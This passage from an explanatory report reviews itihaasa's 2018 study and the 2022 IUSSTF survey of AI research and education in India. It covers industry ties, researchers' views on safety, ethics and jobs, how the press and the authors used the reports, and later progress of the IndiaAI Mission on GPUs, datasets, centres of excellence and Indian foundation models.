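Working with companies also caused problems. itihaasa found that companies usually wanted projects of six months to a year, while academics preferred projects lasting several years. A one-year contract covers only a small part of a PhD, so a professor cannot easily build a student's research around it. Some sponsors treated university researchers like employees, and some researchers were slow to show sponsors their results. Companies were also reluctant to let customer data leave their premises. Professors could get access to a company's data and computers by taking a sabbatical of one or two years there, but this took them away from their students.

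Four years later, participants at the Bengaluru workshop made a similar complaint, that industry needed people who understood operations while academics were working towards longer-term goals. By then most departments had some contact with companies. 49% required a project with industry, such as an internship, and another 39% offered one. Industry collaboration still scored 60 among existing programmes, so departments probably had more difficulty deepening these partnerships than finding a first partner.

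### Safety, ethics and jobs

In the 2018 interviews, researchers said they wanted AI used on social problems to be "fail-safe". itihaasa explained that it should assist people without harming them, either directly or through biases in its training data. For medicine and finance, researchers also wanted systems that could explain their recommendations. An explanation could help a doctor catch a mistaken cancer diagnosis or help a rejected borrower challenge the decision.

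Some researchers were working on a different kind of assurance, using mathematics to set limits on how far an algorithm's results could be from the truth. As itihaasa noted, such guarantees don't reveal the algorithm's reasoning. A hospital could learn from them how accurate a system should be, but not why it reached a particular diagnosis. In itihaasa's account, the interviewees also didn't say how anyone should test whether a system was fail-safe or how much failure would be acceptable.

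Most of them expected no large-scale loss of jobs, and compared AI to the arrival of computers in Indian offices in the 1980s, when new jobs replaced old ones. But they also expected AI to eliminate routine work and data labelling, and thought that displacement might seriously affect one generation. They observed that AI was changing work within a single generation, while earlier technologies had taken several. This considerably qualifies their optimism, because a worker who loses a job at 45 gains little from jobs that appear 20 years later.

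The question also had no time limit, and the people answering it were experts in building AI, not in labour markets. Some of their reassurance relied on AI being "narrow", meaning that each system did one task and usually stopped learning after training. They used this mainly to dismiss fears that AI would destroy humanity. The description was fair for most systems in 2018, but it does not fit today's general-purpose models, so we can't assume the reassurance still applies.

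By 2022, many colleges were not teaching the subjects that these researchers had considered important. Among Bachelor's programmes, 40% required a course in ethics, 32% offered it as an option and 28% did not offer it. Among Master's programmes, the figures were 21%, 36% and 43%. These percentages suggest that about 50 departments answered for Bachelor's programmes and 42 for Master's, so roughly 14 and 18 of them had no such course. IUSSTF and itihaasa insisted that any undergraduate programme must cover ethics, but Master's students, who are closer to designing their own systems, were less likely to be offered it.

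Some departments may have taught ethics within other courses, which the questionnaire would have missed. A European study that IUSSTF and itihaasa summarised had also found very few ethics courses in AI Master's programmes across 13 countries. In the questionnaire, "ethics" meant privacy, fairness and explainability, so the term covered the interviewees' second request but only part of the first. None of the 22 courses on the list dealt specifically with testing whether an AI system is reliable or with what happens when it fails.

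## Who used the reports, and what became of their advice?

The most widely reported finding from itihaasa's work was India's ranking in AI research, third in the world for publications and fifth for citations. The Hindu published it in early 2019, and other news sites and study guides for India's civil service examinations repeated it. Nearly all other documented use of the two reports is by the people and organisations that produced them. No government or parliamentary document is known to cite either report, though one may exist, as may citations in think-tank or academic papers. There is no known link between the reports and any ministry's decision.

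### Press coverage

*India ranks third in research papers on artificial intelligence*, a Chinmaya IAS page for exam candidates, reproduces The Hindu's story. The Hindu names Dayasindhu as one of the 2018 report's authors, and he concludes from the citation rank that "India must work at improving the quality of its research output in AI".

The story nevertheless describes the papers as "high quality" in its first sentence, and later places them in peer-reviewed journals. itihaasa had written only of "citable documents", which include conference papers and don't have to meet any quality standard. Others repeated "high quality" along with the ranking, including The Logical Indian's *India Ranks Third In Artificial Intelligence Research Across The Globe*, Chronicle India's *India Ranks Third in Research on Artificial Intelligence* and the exam-preparation company Vajiram & Ravi.

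The Hindu also reported that 25 researchers "across the country" considered funding adequate. It did not mention that the academics among them came from a few well-supported institutes.

### The authors' own use

Narayanan and Dayasindhu repeated the ranking and their recommendations in *Artificial Intelligence Research in India* (2019), an article in the magazine Geography and You. The magazine gives Narayanan's name as "Krishnan N.", so a search for his surname can miss the article.

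Dayasindhu presented the report at IIIT Bangalore on 27 March 2019, according to *Landscape of AI/ML Research in India* (2019), an announcement from CITAPP, the institute's centre for technology and public policy. The invitation is weak evidence of outside interest, because itihaasa Research and Digital lists Gopalakrishnan as chairman of the institute's board and S. Sadagopan, the institute's founding director, as a member of itihaasa's advisory council. They may not have held these posts at the time, however.

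The 2022 survey reused the 2018 report's list of problems and cited its findings, but itihaasa co-produced that survey. IUSSTF's choice of itihaasa as a partner is more significant. The Indian and American governments created IUSSTF, so this choice is the closest either report came to official recognition.

IUSSTF, itihaasa and IISc launched the 2022 report at their workshop in Bengaluru on 10 and 11 August that year. Narayanan and Dayasindhu spoke there in a session on successful training programmes. IISc's *Developing a Diverse, Robust AI Workforce* shows the heads of two public funding agencies at the launch: Sethuraman Panchanathan of the US National Science Foundation and Sandeep Verma of India's Science and Engineering Research Board. The report therefore reached people who could have acted on it, but it is not known whether either agency did.

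### Six recommendations with earlier origins

itihaasa Research and Digital ended the 2018 report with six recommendations. For each of them, the report also mentions something that the government had already proposed or begun.

| itihaasa's recommendation | Existing government plan or scheme |
|---|---|
| More PhD students, through fellowships and a fund to attract faculty from abroad | The Prime Minister's Research Fellowship, worth INR 70,000 a month |
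| A national computing facility rich in GPUs, and Indian-designed systems | NITI Aayog's proposed AIRAWAT supercomputer; ministry funding for Shakti processors |
| AI problems, tools and datasets specific to India | NITI Aayog's proposed data marketplace and its project on Indian-language tools |
| Multidisciplinary centres of excellence | NITI Aayog's proposed centres for basic and applied research |
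| Grand challenges to unite researchers | Four challenges chosen by the government's AI task force |
| Closer links between laboratories and start-ups | The Atal Innovation Mission's support for academic incubators |

NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, published its *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* in June 2018, six months before itihaasa's report. The paper explains that the finance minister had given NITI Aayog the job of setting up a national AI programme. The paper's plan for centres simplified an earlier one from the Department of Science and Technology's programme on cyber-physical systems, which are machines that computer algorithms monitor or control.

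When the government later built something that resembled one of itihaasa's recommendations, the simplest explanation is that it was following its own plans. According to Suri, the IndiaAI Mission, the national programme that the cabinet approved in March 2024, relied on many recommendations from a government expert group of October 2023.

itihaasa could still have had some influence through private conversations, or by adding to a general consensus. Its more unusual ideas would be a better test. They included using film and television scripts to build speech datasets, making AI suppliers open up their training data, and bringing humanities scholars into the larger AI centres. If a ministry had adopted one of these soon afterwards, that would be much stronger evidence than the purchase of GPUs, which many countries have made.

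### Computing

Shared computing has advanced the furthest of the six recommendations. The IndiaAI Mission has a five-year budget of INR 10,371.92 crore (about INR 104 billion, or US$1.3 billion). That is almost nine times the INR 12 billion over five years in the AI task force's proposal, which itihaasa cited in 2018.

The government does not buy most of the GPUs itself. Companies bid to supply them, and approved users rent them at a subsidised price. The total has grown quickly:

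- January 2025: over 18,000, according to Ravindran and Narayanan, in *AI models for India*.
- Later in 2025: 34,381, according to siliconindia's *IndiaAI Mission Powers Ahead with Subsidised GPUs, Indigenous Models & Skill Push*.
- March 2026: 38,231, according to the news agency IANS (2026).

Later figures are less certain. In February 2026 the IT minister promised 20,000 more GPUs within a week, according to Republic World's *India to Add 20,000 GPUs in a Week* (2026). But Digital India, a government website last updated in November 2026, still gives "more than 38 thousand". A new bidding round is meant to add 10,000.

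Even 38,231 GPUs would be more than 60 times as many as the older IITs and IIIT Hyderabad had between them in 2018. But only 27 of the 190 projects the mission had approved by March 2026 came from academia and researchers, while 78 came from government bodies and 76 from start-ups and small firms.

Much of the capacity also seems to be idle. In August 2026 a minister told parliament that 237 projects had approval for 9.3 million GPU-hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). If all 38,231 GPUs ran day and night, they would supply that in about ten days. The total may leave out the computing for large AI models, which the minister listed separately, and suppliers may not have installed every GPU. But in Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026), a senior official also said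 there was "not enough uptake" in India. The government is therefore likely to encourage suppliers to sell GPU time to foreign customers. In the new bidding round it will also buy five years of it from the winners and pass it on to users.

A national shortage of chips is therefore no longer a good explanation for an Indian laboratory's lack of computing power. Price may be part of the reason. At the subsidised rate of INR 65 per GPU per hour, renting 50 GPUs all year would cost about INR 28 million. That is at least twice what itihaasa's interviewee expected a laboratory to spend on buying 50 to 60 of the cheapest GPUs. The rented chips are far more powerful, though, and the supplier has to keep them cool. Renting suits a group that needs a large machine for a few weeks, but it is expensive for one that needs GPUs every day.

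By February 2026, almost two years after the cabinet approved the mission, the agency running it had received INR 4 billion, or 3.9% of the budget. This figure comes from veda.ng, a personal website that cites a written answer to parliament. Low use of the GPUs may partly explain the small amount, because subsidising rentals costs less when fewer people rent.

Conventional supercomputing capacity has grown more slowly. The National Supercomputing Mission, which began in 2015, had 40 machines with a combined speed of 68 petaflops (68 million billion calculations a second) in September 2026, according to Prokerala's *India's supercomputing capabilities expanding to support AI, weather forecasting, scientific research* (2026). NITI Aayog had wanted 100 petaflops for AIRAWAT alone. The government has now ordered an AI system of about 1,100 petaflops for a data centre in Delhi. Speeds quoted for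 AI machines often refer to less precise arithmetic, however, so these figures may not be comparable.

itihaasa also wanted India to design its own hardware. Tom's Hardware's *India targets creating homegrown GPUs within 2 years* reports that the government plans to commercialise Shakti, itihaasa's example. For now, Indian researchers still depend on imported GPUs.

### Students, data, centres and start-ups

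Progress on research students, itihaasa's first recommendation, is harder to see. The mission had granted more than 200 AI fellowships by 2025, according to siliconindia. Even if all of them had gone to PhD students, they would have filled only 33 to 40 laboratories of the size the 2018 interviewees considered necessary.

India has begun to keep more of its leading researchers. In a talent tracker Suri cites, nearly all of them went abroad in 2019, but almost 20% stayed in 2022. That change came before the IndiaAI Mission, so the mission cannot have caused it. Suri also complains that officials call for more AI courses in their strategies without asking why the best people leave. He recommends bringing them home with internationally competitive salaries. itihaasa had proposed something similar six years earlier, which suggests the problem remained unsolved.

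The mission runs a data platform called AIKosh. The PIB, the government's press office, counted 7,541 datasets there in February 2026. Users had made about 26,000 downloads by December 2025, or only three or four per dataset. The interviewees' main complaint was a lack of clean, well-labelled data, and the count doesn't show whether these datasets meet that standard. In 2025 Suri reported that Sarvam, a well-funded Indian AI company, was using synthetic data because it could not get enough real data. itihaasa had also suggested synthetic data, but as one of several sources.

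Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argues that the mission has its priorities backwards. It spends more than 40% of its budget on computing, which gets cheaper every year without public help, while India's real advantage is its many languages. The argument is incomplete, because a student who needs a GPU this year cannot wait for prices to fall, but it is more persuasive now that suppliers are struggling to find Indian customers.

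The Ministry of Education has set up centres of excellence for AI in health, agriculture, education and sustainable cities, as ISpA's *Vigyan Dhara* describes. In a reply in August 2026, the minister said another 58 had been approved across the states and territories, and 22 of them had started. itihaasa wanted centres that could pay for travel and computing and bring several disciplines together. Suri advised investing deeply in only four to six, and with 58 there is a risk that few will be large enough to do serious research.

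The mission has also launched 11 national hackathons and innovation challenges, which led to 62 prototypes and 20 systems in use at public bodies. These are useful, but smaller than the grand challenges itihaasa wanted, in which each centre of excellence would spend years on one or two problems. itihaasa's model was the American military's contest for driverless vehicles, which ran in 2004, 2005 and 2007 and trained people who later built Google's self-driving car.

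About 40% of the 2018 interviewees already worked with a start-up or had one growing out of their laboratory. IISc has since mentored ARTPARK, a technology park in Bengaluru that plans incubator and accelerator programmes, according to Open Magazine's *Native Intelligence*. The mission also supports companies that build AI models. The PIB describes the first 12 chosen as start-ups, but they include BharatGen, a project led by IIT Bombay, and a laboratory of the large IT company Tech Mahindra. BharatGen is the closest of these to what itihaasa had in mind, since it turns university research directly into a product.

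### Later work by itihaasa and Narayanan

itihaasa returned to two of these themes. In January 2025 it published *Driving Deep-Tech Startups in India*, and in April 2026 a report whose subtitle calls brain-inspired hardware "the Key to Sustainable AI". The second subject also goes back to 2018. The AI report of that year described chips in which only about 1% of the artificial neurons work at any moment, and explained that they would need new hardware.

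Narayanan has written mainly about which AI models India should build. Vision IAS's *After DeepSeek* (2025), another exam guide, summarises an article he and Balaraman Ravindran wrote for The Indian Express in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful low-cost model. They made a fuller case that year in *AI models for India*, which is about foundation models. Developers train these models on broad data and then adapt them to many tasks.

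Ravindran and Narayanan want India to build its own foundation models for sensitive areas such as national security, health care and government, and to use foreign models in other areas. Because training a large model from scratch takes a lot of data and money, they see smaller models for particular fields as the immediate opportunity. These cost less to run and are easier to control, though the authors accept that smaller models reason less well.

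They think Indian languages need research of their own. Before a model can process text, software must split it into pieces, and a method that works for English may fail for other languages. The Tamil word for "book" changes its ending depending on whether the book is the subject, the object or the owner of something. If the software drops the ending, the model loses that information. They also want tests written in Indian languages, because tests translated from English miss how people speak.

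They propose shared public infrastructure for AI, modelled on Aadhaar (India's digital identity system) and UPI (its instant payment system). It would give start-ups and universities access to data, computing and training tools. They also call for research on fairness across India's dialects and social groups, and for a thorough study of AI's effect on jobs in a country with a large informal workforce. Their view on jobs is more cautious than that of the 2018 report, whose interviewees mostly expected no large-scale losses. Narayanan has since co-written a paper on how algorithms manage gig workers, according to CeRAI.

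Dayasindhu took a different line in The Times of India, where he and Rishikesha Krishnan, the director of IIM Bangalore, called for a national team to build general-purpose foundation models good enough to compete internationally. Smaller models and applications could then be built on these. *We need to Replicate Aadhaar Experience in Foundational AI* argues that the United States and China may one day restrict access to their own models. The two men also propose recruiting leading Indian specialists at home and abroad and giving customers incentives to use the Indian models.

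Both pairs welcome the government's call for Indian models, want them to be cheap to build, and think India needs some capability of its own. Both also use Aadhaar and UPI as examples, but Ravindran and Narayanan draw from them the lesson of a shared platform on which anyone can build, while Krishnan and Dayasindhu draw the lesson of a concentrated effort by talented people under a strong leader.

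The main disagreement is about what to build first. Ravindran and Narayanan accept that small models may at first rely on larger foreign ones, and this dependence worries Krishnan and Dayasindhu. Open models reduce the risk, because a foreign government can't easily take back a model that Indians have already downloaded. But the government could still cut off the next version, and a small model built on an old one would gradually fall behind.

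Opinion is divided on whether India should build its own large language model or adapt existing ones, according to the Singapore research institute ISAS (2026). The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, which advises the Indian government, favours investing in Indian foundation models, partly because foreign ones may represent Indian languages poorly.

By August 2026 the government had chosen 20 proposals, 12 for large models that handle several kinds of data and eight for small language models. Sarvam has already released a model with 105 billion parameters, the numbers learned in training. Each applicant keeps the rights to its work, so the government is paying for large models but has not assembled the single national team that Krishnan and Dayasindhu wanted.
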